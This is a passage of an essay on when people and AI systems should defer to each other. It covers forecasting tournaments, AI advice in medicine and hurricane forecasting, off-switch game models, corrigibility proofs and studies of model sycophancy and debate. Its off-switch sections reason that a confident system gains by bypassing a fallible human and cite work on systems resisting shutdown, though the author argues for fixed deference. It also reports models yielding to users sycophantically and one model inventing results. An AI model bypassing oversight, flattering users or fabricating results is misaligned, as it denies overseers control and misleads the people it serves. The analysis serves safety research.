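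An outsider who thought the two groups equally reliable would get 10% by averaging their final probabilities, or 1.7% by averaging the log-odds. Either figure is far from what at least one of the groups believed. But the groups may not have seen each other as epistemic peers on this question. The superforecasters had good records on short-term questions, while most of the concerned participants had spent longer studying AI. Lewis faced the same problem when choosing experts on religion.

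The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by about 2030 and would change people's minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and the concerned group less worried if it didn't. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, on average. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this is partly to be expected, because people who knew of a question likely to settle most of their dispute would already disagree less.

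The groups differed on other cruxes. The concerned group cared most about progress in aligning AI systems with human intentions, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and AI systems that caused harm by seeking power. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds. So the participants treated other people's opinions as evidence, even though eight weeks of hearing from their opponents had changed their own opinions so little.

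The two groups agreed about more than the headline figures suggest. The sceptics thought there was a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group thought the chance was 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause a disaster such as extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. They differed much more about timing. The median year in which participants expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

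They also started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the view that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with many large mammals. These starting points were much like different priors, because each group used its own assumptions to judge the other's arguments.

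One reader of the institute's summary thought that the concerned group should have moved much further. He argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one which fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is probably wrong. He added that the concerned group had more reason to be biased, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. His argument gives them good reason to doubt themselves, but it assumes that the superforecasters' skill extends to AI in 2100.

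The project is strong evidence that intelligent, well-informed people can argue for weeks without agreeing. It can't show how far they should have changed their views, because nobody yet knows who is right. The institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, so others might be easier to persuade. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports what scholars said after taking part in similar projects on other subjects. About 34% said someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

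### Who was right about AI progress?

The first results from the 2022 tournament favoured the experts on AI. Four of the questions were about AI's scores on standard tests and when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For the Olympiad, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

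If the four results were independent, they would together be about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But all four happened because AI improved faster than people expected, so they are closer to a single piece of evidence. Each result alone was only two to four times as likely on the experts' forecasts.

The experts' advantage also didn't extend to the other subjects. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about green technology. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views about long-term risks. Following the best forecasters would therefore do little to help a modest person settle the dispute over AI catastrophe.

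Since 2025 the institute has run a larger panel that regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. The newest check on its forecasts is by the writer Benjamin Todd, a panel member. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that experts had done better but were still too cautious. The table combines some of his comparisons with figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

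| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd, well above the average forecast) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a human expert | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
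| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Mathematics surprised people most. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That is about 6% a year if the chance is the same every year. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, less than a year after the forecast was published.

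According to Todd, most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses a test on which AI did worse than forecasters had expected.

The errors about AI's abilities are a problem for modesty because experts, superforecasters and the public mostly erred in the same direction, so averaging their forecasts wouldn't have helped much. The leaders of AI companies were more accurate, though many people dismissed their forecasts as self-interested. Todd says that a person would have done well by assuming that whatever these leaders predicted within six months would take six to 18 months. The chief executive in Cowen and Hanson's example treats her sales department's forecasts in the same way. But Todd worked out his correction after seeing the results, and choosing the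 right one in advance would have been much harder.

Events seem to have changed forecasters' minds more than arguments did. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, the institute asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 means a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 10 means a change comparable to the rise of humans. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups halved in nine months. By then the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.

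This fits the sceptics' statement in 2023 that they would respond to demonstrations, not theory. The comparison is indirect, because the panel has different members and the question was about AI's importance, not its danger. The two groups may also have moved closer because they saw the same events, without giving each other's opinions any more weight.

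## When people should rely on an AI system's judgement

Much like Ames when she heard Boyd's estimate, a person deciding how far to trust an AI system needs to know how often the system has been right on similar questions, whether it has information they lack, and whether it tends to make the same mistakes they do. They also need to know whether it reports its best estimate. Conversation calibration, described earlier, relies on records of past cases, and good records now exist for some AI systems.

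### Hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's track and strength every six hours, then checks its forecasts against what happened. In 2025 its forecasters began using a model from Google DeepMind. This model learned patterns from past weather and nearly 5,000 storms, whereas physics-based models solve equations for the atmosphere. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

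The model now predicts storm tracks better than the experts who use it. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found that in 2025 it slightly outperformed the official Atlantic forecasts up to three days ahead. Its lead had grown by early September 2026, when its five-day track forecasts beat the official ones by as much as 30%, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

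This record doesn't carry over to other questions, even about the same storm. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) describes Hurricane Isaias, which hit the Florida Panhandle in October. DeepMind's model predicted the location from the start, while conventional models first pointed to Louisiana. However, the official forecast was better on the storm's strength. An AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts was far more uneven. It also beat the official track forecasts in 2025, but Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that it had no skill in predicting strength.

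Forecasters see the DeepMind model's prediction before they issue their own, so they could match its accuracy on tracks by copying it. The model's track for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September, was the most accurate overall, but it jumped back and forth between updates while the official track moved steadily east. Officials can't plan an evacuation around a forecast that swings every six hours, so the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency. This justifies publishing a forecast that differs from the model's, but not believing that forecast over the model's.

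Whether the forecasters can improve on the model depends on how strongly their errors correlate with the model's. Suppose the model's errors are 70% as large as the forecasters'. If the errors were independent, the best combination would give the model about two-thirds of the weight, and its error would be 18% smaller than the model's own. But if the correlation were 0.7, the forecasters' view would add nothing. In general, a less accurate adviser stops being useful when the correlation reaches the ratio of the smaller error size to the larger. The real correlation is probably high, because the forecasters have already seen the model's prediction.

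Physics-based models may be more useful as a second opinion. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says these models make different errors from AI models. He also says the official forecast is more skilful than any single model, but the National Hurricane Center's figures for 2025 contradict this for Atlantic tracks up to three days ahead.

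### When the answer key is wrong

Most people who disagree with an AI system can't wait a few days to see who was right, but sometimes they can check the reasoning. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3.

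The agent's score looked lower at first because several of its answers differed from the experts' solutions. When the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own work, and the agent had been right in each of these cases.

Suppose an expert gets 90% of these problems right and the agent gets 98% right, their errors are independent, and they give different answers when both are wrong. They will disagree on 11.8% of problems: the agent alone is right on 9.8%, she alone is right on 1.8%, and both are wrong on 0.2%. So when they disagree, there is an 83% chance that the agent is right and a 15% chance that she is. She should expect to find the mistake in her own work, but she should be much less confident in the agent's answer than its 98% record alone would justify.

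The experts could recheck their calculations, so they didn't have to defer to the agent on trust. But they had less reason to recheck answers that matched the agent's. Some had also used AI tools to find their solutions, so a few errors they shared with the agent may remain.

It also matters which system gives the advice. Two agents built on models with downloadable weights solved only 27 and 21 of the 50 problems. One of them and a Google agent that solved 34 both used formulas for five-dimensional spacetime in a four-dimensional problem, a mistake an expert would have noticed.

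A good record at calculation is also weak evidence that an AI system can judge which calculations are worth doing. Chandra and colleagues report, though only as an impression from their own experience, that agents asked for new problems tend to dwell on uninteresting details and are poor at switching to an easier problem when the original proves too hard.

### People and systems working together

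Letting a person make the final decision after hearing a system's advice can lead to worse decisions than relying on the system alone. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the system, and to hurt when the system was better.

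In a trial of GPT-4, a model from 2023, fifty physicians worked through complex written cases, and half of them could consult the model. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews this trial together with other studies of doctors using AI.

If the physicians had copied the model, they would have gained 18 points instead of two. They gave its advice far too little weight, as people often do with each other's advice. The researchers suggested that some physicians asked it poor questions, or dismissed correct answers that conflicted with their first impressions, but the trial didn't test either explanation. Newer models are much stronger, so the trial is better evidence of how physicians use advice than of what AI can do now.

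Radiologists have done better. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists or with the help of AI. The AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
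|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The last difference could be due to chance, but the first probably isn't. The radiologists using AI also had 44% less reading to do. They did better than radiologists working alone, but no group in the trial had AI read the mammograms by itself, so we can't tell whether AI and radiologists together did better than AI alone would have.

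Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when people can easily check its advice. A radiologist can look again at the area the system has marked. But a physician who reads a fluent argument for a rare diagnosis has to do almost as much work to check it as to reach a diagnosis herself, so she struggles to tell good advice from bad. No trial has tested this explanation, but it also fits the physics problems, where the experts could find their own errors once they knew where to look.

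### Following bad advice

People can also trust a system too much. In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale with advice that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten pieces of advice were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the right rating and includes an overall figure calculated for those 40 mammograms.

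| Radiologists' experience | When the advice was right | When the advice was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% | 64% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% | 71% |

Someone who copied all of the system's advice would have been right 70% of the time, which is better than the two less experienced groups of radiologists managed. The radiologists followed most of the bad advice, but they also rejected some of the good advice, so the problem wasn't simply that they relied on it too heavily, as is usually concluded. Telling them to trust the system less would have helped in some cases and hurt in others, so they needed a better way to tell good advice from bad.

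A system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In another small study, ten British radiologists looked at mammograms with cancers that an AI system had missed. Working alone, they typically found 71% of these cancers, but when they used the system they found only 39%. They seem to have treated the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing was wrong.

Training may not prevent people from being misled by an AI system's wrong advice. Researchers gave advice from a language model to 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the course reduced the harm. In a further experiment, the same wrong advice did about as much damage when physicians thought it came from a human expert, so the problem isn't specific to AI.

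One remedy is for the person and the AI system to form their opinions separately. Sánchez recommends that clinicians form their own hypotheses before they consult a system. Some breast-screening programmes have gone further. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which AI acted as a third reader and the two radiologists couldn't see its results. If the AI gave a mammogram a high enough risk score, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This prevents the radiologists from copying the system, and the study found this method superior to the conventional one.

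Independent judgement is harder to preserve over the years. At four Polish clinics, 19 experienced doctors performed colonoscopies without AI both before and after the clinics introduced it for routine use. They found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before the change and 22.4% after it. Differences in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall, because the study only compared two three-month periods. But if doctors do lose skill through routine use of AI, they will become less able to catch its mistakes.

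### Explanations and stated confidence

An explanation should help if it lets a person check the answer. Many explanations of AI predictions don't do this. Software often produces them after the prediction by approximating what the model did, and different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation may make people trust a system more without helping them spot its errors. Vaccaro and her co-authors found no clear benefit from showing people either explanations or the system's confidence.

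In principle, if a system's stated confidence is 95% for one patient and 55% for another, a doctor knows that the second case needs more of her attention. This works only if the system is calibrated, which she can't determine from a handful of patients.

The Epic Sepsis Model shows how long poor performance can go unnoticed. Hundreds of American hospitals used it to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors had seen the alerts one at a time, so none of them could have calculated these figures without someone collecting the results across many patients.

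A system can also have an excellent record of predicting the wrong thing. One commercial program chose patients for extra care by predicting what their treatment would cost. American hospitals spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated how ill the Black patients were. When researchers simulated a version that predicted illness instead of cost, the share of Black patients among those chosen for extra care rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

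### Systems with aims of their own

The agreement theorems assume that people sincerely report what they believe. If Boyd wanted to sell Ames a treatment, Ames could no longer infer from his 3% estimate that the scan was clear. An AI system's answers may likewise serve its developer's interests, or aims that its training produced by accident.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that competition can sometimes solve this problem. Its example is a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are two companies, and each cares about the patient but also gains 0.2 when the doctor prescribes its drug and loses 0.2 when she prescribes its rival's.

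| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the patient | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Company A's payoff | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Company B's payoff | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Average of the companies' payoffs | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Suppose drug A is better for the patient, but company B would rather sell drug B. If the doctor had only company B's AI model, it might mislead her. With both companies in the market, their biases cancel, and the average of their payoffs equals the benefit to the patient.

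The general condition is that some weighted average of the companies' payoffs must be close to the user's own payoff. If u is the user's payoff, U₁ to Uₖ are the companies' payoffs, the weights w₁ to wₖ add up to 1 and c is a constant, then for every action and every state of the world

> |w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε

In the simplest version of the theorem, each company releases a model. The user tests them all and relies only on the one that gives her the best results. Once no company could gain by changing its model, she does almost as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model, losing at most 2ε.

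1. Suppose she were losing more than 2ε. If any company released a perfectly aligned model, she would choose it.
2. Her payoff would then rise by more than 2ε. The weighted average of the companies' payoffs stays within ε of hers, apart from the constant, so it would rise too.
3. If the average rises, at least one company must gain. That company would therefore release the aligned model, so the market hadn't settled after all.

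She doesn't need to know the weights or average the models' answers, and no company has to share her aims. Collina and colleagues prove that the same limit holds for a user who consults all the models each time, provided a perfectly aligned model could have led her to the best decision.

The result fails when the companies share a bias. Suppose both also gained 0.2 whenever the doctor prescribed a drug instead of exercise. No choice of weights would remove this bias, so ε would be at least 0.1, and the doctor could lose 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging has the same problem when people make the same mistakes.

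Collina and colleagues also tested whether real models' biases tend to cancel. They took 100 versions of a language model, each with a differently worded prompt, and had them rate films. Measured against people's average ratings, the best weighted average had a squared error about 71% lower than the best single version. A plain average did worse than the best single version. In simulated markets with up to six companies, users usually did better than the theorem guarantees, and in most cases much of the gain came from adding a second company.

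Real markets may not meet the condition. If developers all aim at the user's interests and miss in random, independent directions, a large enough set of models will meet it. But for ten possible actions, 100 possible states and an ε of 0.1, the proof requires about 530 models for 95% confidence that the set meets the condition. Far fewer companies make leading models, and the models' errors probably aren't independent, since companies train them on much of the same text. The theorem also assumes that users can tell which model serves them best. A hospital might be able to measure this by following its patients, but someone asking for political advice could not.

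### Can an AI system be an authority?

If a system is far more accurate than any person, it may seem pointless to weigh its answers against our own. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that when we recognise someone as an authority, their belief should replace our own reasons instead of being added to them. Mixing in our own judgement would only make us less accurate. The physicians who consulted GPT-4 mixed in theirs and scored 16 points lower than the model.

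Linda Zagzebski holds that people who defer to an authority should set their own reasons aside. Jennifer Lackey objects that they then can't recognise when the authority says something absurd. If an AI system uses five-dimensional formulas in a four-dimensional calculation, a physicist should not accept the result, however good the system's record. Zagzebski's view is strongest when the system has a long record on the same kind of question and the person has no good way to check its answer. Lackey's objection matters most when a mistake would be obvious to someone who looked for it.

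Philosophers also disagree about whether an AI system can be an authority. Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine argue that expertise requires understanding and that AI systems lack it. Rico Hauswald defends a functional account, on which a system can be an authority without having beliefs or intentions.

For someone who only wants to know where a hurricane will go, reliability matters more than understanding. Google DeepMind says its own researchers can't fully explain how the model is so accurate with such coarse data, and Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher quoted by Meszaros, is uncomfortable about not knowing why it gets the right answer. The more accurate forecast is still preferable, but there is a risk in relying on a track record, which is a good guide only while new cases resemble the old ones. A forecaster who understands the physics may notice that a storm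 is unlike any the model has learned from, which she couldn't see from the model's record alone.

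## When an AI system should yield to people or to other systems

When a person or another system disagrees with an AI system, the AI can yield in belief, by changing its credence, or in action, by letting someone else decide what happens. It can do one without the other. Yudkowsky's imagined superintelligence, for example, could correctly believe that it was wiser than people and still let them switch it off.

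### Letting a person say no

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can yield to a person over whether to act. The robot aims to do whatever is best for her, but isn't sure how much a certain act would be worth to her. It can act at once, bypassing her off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or tell her its plan and wait for her to allow the act or switch it off.

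Suppose a robot can take an action that is worth +10 with 90% probability and −20 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20, or 7. If the robot waits for a person who always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and vetoes it when it is harmful, so the expected value is 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for such a person is never worse than acting at once or not acting, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. Her answer adds information and waiting for it does no harm, so an ideal decision-maker can't expect to choose worse by waiting.

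A real person sometimes gives the wrong answer. If she does so with probability e, waiting is worth 9(1 − e) − 2e, or 9 − 11e.

| | Robot is 90% sure | Robot is 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 7 | 9.7 |
| Wait for someone who never errs | 9 | 9.9 |
| Wait for someone who errs at rate e | 9 − 11e | 9.9 − 10.1e |
| Waiting is better if e is below | 18% | 2% |

If a robot were certain that an act was good, any risk of human error would be a reason not to wait for a person's approval. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise found that when people are fallible, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

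In this example, waiting loses value mainly through vetoes of good acts, because good acts are nine times as common as harmful ones. A cautious person who caught every harmful act but also vetoed a quarter of the good ones would reduce the value of waiting to 6.75. The robot would then serve her better, in expectation, by bypassing her.

A single error rate is a simplification, much like the one in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the person err less often when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the act's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they find that the gain from waiting is

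> σ²s − |μ|c

Here s is how steeply the person's chance of allowing the act rises with its value, on average, and c is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. So the robot has more reason to wait for her if it is very uncertain about the act's value and she is a good judge, and less if the value seems clear and she often overrules it. The paper's example of someone a robot shouldn't wait for is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a driverless car.

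A robot that asks a person what she wants could also misunderstand her. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes an assistant called Rob that is 90% sure Alice would like an expensive hotel. Asking her before booking raises the expected value only from 40 to 40.5, so Rob should book without asking if it mishears more than about 1.2% of her answers. Neth adds that some systems might not value information at all. A system that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence because it could be misleading, and one that doubts it will update correctly can have good reason to turn down free information.

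### When the system becomes surer

The limit on e fell from 18% to 2% because the robot became more certain, and a capable system will tend to become more certain as it learns. If a system defers only because it is uncertain, it will stop deferring when it has learned enough. Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, raised this objection with the Berkeley group that developed the off-switch game, and called it the problem of fully updated deference.

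A robot might disable its switch before it knows whether an act is good, study people until it knows, and only then decide. This plan is worth 9, as much as asking someone who never errs and more than asking any real person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their game leaves this plan out, because the person's choice is the robot's only source of information. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a related result by Garber and colleagues, who show that private information can lead even a system with the right aims to resist being switched off.

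Defenders of the approach can reply that a system which has learned what people want no longer needs an off switch. This is true if the range of aims it initially considered included the right one. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that tries to satisfy people's preferences and plans to fill the universe with paperclips in their favourite colour, but isn't sure which colour that is. More evidence would tell it the colour, but might never lead it to doubt that it should make paperclips. People want an off switch partly because designers could make a mistake like this, so a defence that assumes they haven't made one is not very reassuring.

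Designers could also try to keep the system uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an overly uncertain robot is less useful to the person it serves, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

The more promising reply is to make deference a fixed commitment. Aran Nayebi, who also studied agreement between agents with different priors, does this in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025). He gives the system separate aims in strict order of priority and ranks keeping the off switch working above the task. No gain on the task can therefore outweigh disabling the switch, however sure the system is that disabling it would be good. He proves that such a system stays open to correction in a version of the off-switch game, without assuming that the system is unsure what people want.

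A fixed commitment to wait for the person's decision loses value when the robot's confidence is justified. If the robot is 99% sure and the person errs 10% of the time, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting 8.9, so the commitment loses about 0.8 each time. But if the robot's acts turn out well only 80% of the time when it is 99% sure, acting is worth 4 and waiting 6.8. A designer who thinks there is more than about a 22% chance that the robot is this overconfident should prefer the commitment. The robot can't make this comparison reliably because it would have to use the confidence that is in doubt.

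I find this the best argument for a fixed commitment. It requires only that people's mistakes differ from the system's, not that people be wiser than the system. The commitment still has to survive training, which Nayebi's proof assumes, and a person can't use a veto well if the system's account of its plan is misleading.

### Deference as a strategy

The AI researcher Richard Ngo gives a more general account of when deference makes sense in *moral strategies at different capability levels*. He distinguishes three attitudes that an agent can take towards others:

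- Care means promoting their welfare, and suits agents who are much less capable, such as infants and animals.
- Cooperation means respecting their ability to pursue their own goals, through honesty and fairness for example, and suits agents of similar ability.
- Deference means obedience and loyalty, and suits trustworthy agents who are much more capable.

Deference also helps groups coordinate. An army whose soldiers each followed their own plan would probably do worse than one that followed a mediocre general. But Ngo thinks people easily defer too much, because a more capable agent is usually better at deception, and cult leaders take advantage of this.

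On Ngo's account, an AI system that became more capable than people would have less and less strategic reason to defer to them. Ngo calls deference "inherently unnatural" for agents far more capable than those around them. A system that followed this pattern would end up caring for people as parents care for infants, without needing their consent. This supports MIRI's objection and is another reason not to let a system's deference depend on its own estimate of who is more capable.

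Ngo recommends that agents who can't fully trust those they might defer to rely partly on strong principles. A commenter on the post explains that simple principles leave little room for cherry-picking, and that acting on them depends less on one's particular beliefs. Another commenter objects that manipulation could also produce the principles. That is possible, but talking a system out of "never disable the switch" is harder than convincing it that disabling the switch is safe in one case.

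### Giving in to users

A system is wrong to yield in belief when it changes its answer just to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked eight current language models 200 questions, with the models' reasoning modes switched off. In each conversation, a scripted user then pushed a particular answer three times. When a question had a known answer, the user always pushed a wrong one.

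| Type of question | Share of conversations in which the model ended up endorsing the user's answer |
|---|---|
| Plain facts | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles where one clue refutes the user | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzles where at least four clues are needed | 29.7% |
| Contested policies | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

The models mostly adopted the user's answer when they couldn't solve the puzzle themselves. Among the harder puzzles, they adopted it in 35.5% of conversations about those they couldn't reliably solve, and in 3.5% of conversations about those they could. When two of the models were also run at maximum reasoning effort, they solved nearly all the puzzles and never adopted a wrong answer to any of them.

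How the user argued made little difference. Simply repeating the answer worked in 15.0% of conversations, slightly more often than adding fallacies or emotional appeals. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested five models that handle images and text, also found that a plain statement was more effective than appeals to authority or to what other people think.

Other tests have found more sycophancy. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that just asking "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, and that false claims from the user overturned 13–27.5% of correct judgements. Such rates depend heavily on which questions the researchers choose, as the table shows.

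Some of this yielding may be reasonable. A model that can't solve a puzzle has little reason to prefer its own guess to the answer of a user who sounds sure, and nothing in the conversation shows that the user is following a script and is always wrong. *BASIL* (2025) therefore compares how a model changes its mind with how Bayes' rule would require it to, given the model's own stated probabilities. By that standard, a model can also change its mind too little. But even a model that is right to drop its guess shouldn't endorse the user's answer as if it had checked it.

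### Can language models follow Bayes' rule?

A system can respond correctly to a disagreement only if it can update on evidence. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested this with invented proteins. They gave models a prior over eight classes of protein, the exact probability of every test result for each class, and the results of up to six tests. Without reasoning, the models' posteriors soon drifted far from the correct ones. When the models also chose which tests to run, their final probability for the true class was at least 30 percentage points below an ideal Bayesian's. With reasoning, the newer models came close to the exact answers, and one matched the ideal Bayesian.

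In a harder version, no simple formula gives the probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, recognised that it needed a simulation but couldn't run one, and sometimes made up the results. When Filbry and colleagues let it write and run code, it matched the ideal Bayesian here too.

Researchers asked models for credences about related future events, and checked whether a bettor could use the answers to make a guaranteed profit. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the bettor could do so in more than half of cases for almost every model and type of test. When they asked the questions in a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one case in 30 for another model. Two conversations with the same model may therefore not have a common prior, so agreement theorems don't automatically apply to copies of one system.

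*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models update their beliefs more consistently with the theorem. But in the mock trials of *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), every model departed from Bayes' rule even when told to follow it.

The protein problems are also easier than a real disagreement in one important way, because the model is given the probability of each result under each hypothesis. When a user objects, the model isn't given how often similar users object to correct answers.

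### Debating and voting

Developers sometimes have several copies of a model debate a question before answering it. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compares this with taking the most common of five separate answers. The table shows two small models' average accuracy on seven sets of questions.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
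| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Choi and colleagues also explain why debate adds so little. In their mathematical model, each copy has some probability of answering correctly and treats every answer it receives as evidence. If this probability is 60%, then on average 60% of the answers each copy receives are right, so its own probability stays at 60% however many rounds of debate there are. But if there are only two possible answers and the copies answer independently, a majority vote among five copies will be right 68% of the time.

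Their proof assumes that the copies only count answers, so debate might do better than a vote if one copy could spot a mistake in another's argument. Later experiments have found little sign of this. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models and found that debate beat a single answer by three to seven points on three of four tasks. It had no advantage over a vote among nine separate answers, which used about as much computation. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate was slightly better than voting on average, with many gains and losses cancelling out.

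Debate can also eliminate correct answers. In one test in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), at least one of ten copies had the right answer to 75% of the questions before the debate and 73% after it.

Agreeable words also don't show that anyone has changed their mind. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had models discuss opinion questions. The models expressed strong agreement in 71–96% of replies when instructed to use a friendly tone, and in 10–19% when instructed to be hostile. Yet they kept their initial choice more than 90% of the time.

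These results fit the agreement theorems well. Ames and Boyd gained from talking because one had seen a blood test and the other a scan. Copies of a model that have read the same question have no differing evidence to exchange. Qian cites an earlier study in which debate did help when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see.

### Why copies are poor witnesses

Voting among copies also has a limit. Suppose a model has learned a misconception that makes every copy wrong on the same 10% of questions, and each copy is right 95% of the time on the others. One copy is right 85.5% of the time overall. A vote among many copies removes the occasional errors but not the misconception, so its accuracy cannot exceed 90%. Five independent systems with the same 85.5% accuracy would reach about 98% by majority vote.

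Different models share many mistakes too, probably because developers train them on much of the same text and in similar ways. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both missed a question with three wrong options, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same developer made the same mistakes more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different developers.

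Different AI models' errors can be very highly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), different models' errors in estimating quantities had a correlation of 0.59. By the usual formula for shared errors, 30 such estimates are worth about 1.65 independent ones. *Hidden Clones* (2026) calculates that 17 models that answer questions about images are worth fewer than three independent voters.

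A majority can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. When models failed, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

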